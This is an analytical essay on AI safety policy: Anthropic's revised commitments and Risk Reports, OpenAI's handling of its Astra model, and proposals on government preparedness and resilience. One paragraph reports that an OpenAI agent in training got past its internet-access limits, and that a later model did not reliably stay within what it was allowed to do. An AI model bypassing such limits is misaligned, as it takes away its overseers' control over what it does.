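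Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk now that it no longer promises to pause. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy had allowed it to relax its protections if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

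In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk and explains why the company went ahead. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. A separate Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund consider both documents valuable, but they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. They also point out that a company which blames its retreat on competition should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. By July the policy had reached *Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps both documents.

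An if-then commitment is most useful when it is demanding, but not so demanding that the company would rather deny that the "if" has happened than keep it. Anthropic's old promise was probably too demanding, and its Roadmap may demand too little.

### OpenAI "cannot rule out" a danger

OpenAI faced a similar test in August. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally placed the model at that level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group.

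Here an if-then policy did roughly what its designers intended, because a finding about capability led to tighter controls, though reaching the highest level did not prevent a release. The wording of the finding matters a good deal. If tests leave a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a company that acts when it cannot rule the ability out will add protections, while one that waits until the ability is more likely than not will do nothing. The first standard is stricter and suits Karnofsky's grey zone. But as models improve, companies may be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any of them, and the finding will then not help anyone decide which models need the most care.

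OpenAI's longer pauses came after incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

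Anthropic also paused some work, six months after dropping its promise to do so. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. These events are evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for years, as the old promise might have required. In each case, the company decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again.

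### Keeping options open

Governments don't know which rules they will need, so Winter and Bullock advise them to avoid heavy regulation now and build the capacity to regulate well later. They call this approach radical optionality. Their premises are that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that the state will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do that takes years.

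Their recommendations include confidential reporting, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better security against theft. They emphasize hiring most. Private salaries can be many times what a government pays, so they suggest a reserve corps of outside experts officials could call on in an emergency. Britain gives AISI roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain's funding is far too low. They would also let agencies update a law's definition of a covered model, so that a development like DeepSeek would not make the law obsolete.

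A rough calculation shows why people with different views of the risk might pay for preparation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that strict regulation becomes necessary, that getting it wrong would cost $500 billion, and that preparation raises the chance of getting it right from 40% to 70%. Preparation is then worth $30 billion. For someone who puts the chance of needing such regulation at only 1%, it is still worth $1.5 billion, which would pay for many experts.

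Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit. They say a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over. Their argument has the same weakness as assigning an enormous loss to a catastrophe in the decision rule, because almost any measure would then be justified. It would also be a poor guide to choosing between measures, since officials have limited time and attention however much money they get.

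Winter and Bullock's plan also depends on governments acting in time. They argue against overriding state AI laws before there is a federal replacement, citing the fact that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. The Senate rejected such an override by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. But a Congress too slow to replace state laws may also be too slow to use the options they want to preserve. They support rules that take effect when a stated danger appears, which would help. They do not recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them against its critics or opponents. That fear is sensible, but without such powers officials could be well informed about a danger and unable to do much about it.

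Dean Ball gives similar advice, though he is more suspicious of regulation. He was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and he does not doubt that AI will become very powerful. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He worries about path dependency, in which an early rule shapes an industry and becomes hard to undo. For example, he said that restricting models anyone can download might give a few companies dangerous power over everyone else, or it might be wise, and he thought nobody yet knew enough to say which.

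Ball prefers "robust" measures, which people are unlikely to regret in any plausible future. For instance, some of the techniques that stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon could also stop it from encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after the reasoning abilities of newer models impressed him. Someone who says the evidence is too weak for now should be willing to reconsider when it changes, as Ball did.

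Ball also holds that a democratic government is meant to react to problems more than anticipate them. Reacting works well when people can survive the first serious failure and learn from it, but badly if that failure is a catastrophe, and Ball himself thinks governments are the right bodies to deal with unlikely disasters. The lack of a rule can create path dependency too, because a regulator will find it much harder to take a product away once millions of customers rely on it.

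### Preparing for what gets through

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity, will change the economy over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. That would leave more time to gather evidence. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and explaining what kinds of evidence they would find most useful.

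Their other main recommendation is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage a harm does. This helps when people don't know where the harm will come from or whether anyone can prevent it. When a user asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can still catch a phishing email. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used. Many of them, such as more secure software and a stronger press, would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

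Ball makes the same case for biology. He worked on the American rules meant to make synthetic DNA companies check their customers and orders. A determined attacker might get past those checks, so he would add intelligence work and monitoring for new diseases. If each of these three defences independently stops 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through. But if one attacker in ten is skilled enough to evade all three, nearly 11% get through. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the defences share a weakness.

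Narayanan and Kapoor warn against nonproliferation, which means limiting who may hold powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect such limits to require ever more intrusive enforcement. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, many people would depend on the same systems, and a single flaw could affect them all at once. Defenders would also have fewer tools.

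People who think catastrophe is likely can accept much of this and still want limits. A limit that lasts only a year could give hospitals and power companies time to fix their software before attackers get the same tools, which is one argument for OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. Resilience also does little against a harm that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such scenarios rest on speculation about systems beyond human control. But if change comes faster than they expect, there will be less time to build the defences they recommend.

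Resilience can also fail because nobody pays for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the benefits of preparing for failure spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations. Company safety policies therefore concentrate on prevention. But even if prevention works 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once against 100 separate dangers.

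Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for the same set of emergencies. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the register could then find gaps before a crisis, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut a system down. Nuclear safety and pandemic planning already use comparable arrangements, but these took decades to build, and companies may be reluctant to reveal plans that limit their freedom later.

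### What the worried and the unworried can both support

The table shows how these measures should look to two people who accept most of the arguments for them but disagree about the danger.

| Measure | If catastrophe seems likely | If catastrophe seems remote | Both in favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies and incident reports | Good, but far from enough | Good if the paperwork is light | Yes |
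| Protection for whistleblowers | Good | Good | Yes |
| Government testing and expert staff | Good, at almost any cost | Good, at a modest cost | Yes |
| Secure software, checks on DNA orders, disease monitoring | Good, but weak against the worst cases | Good, because they also help against ordinary crime and illness | Yes |
| Mandatory outside audits | Good | Good only with a clear standard | Partly |
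| If-then rules | Good if weak evidence can trigger them | Good if only strong evidence can | On the form, not the trigger |
| Limits on who may hold the strongest models | Good, even if they only buy time | Bad | No |
| A long pause in development | Good if competitors also stop | Bad | No |

The shared measures are worth adopting, but they don't settle the most consequential decisions. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability still has to decide whether to release the model. Governments have to decide whether anyone may publish a model for others to download, and publication is very hard to reverse. Congress has to decide whether a federal law should replace stronger state laws or only set a minimum. More evidence would help with each decision, but the people deciding would still differ over how much risk to accept and who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

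The same is true of ending a pause. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could learn more about those safeguards from incident reports and audits, but someone would still have to decide how much confidence is enough and whether OpenAI should make that judgment.
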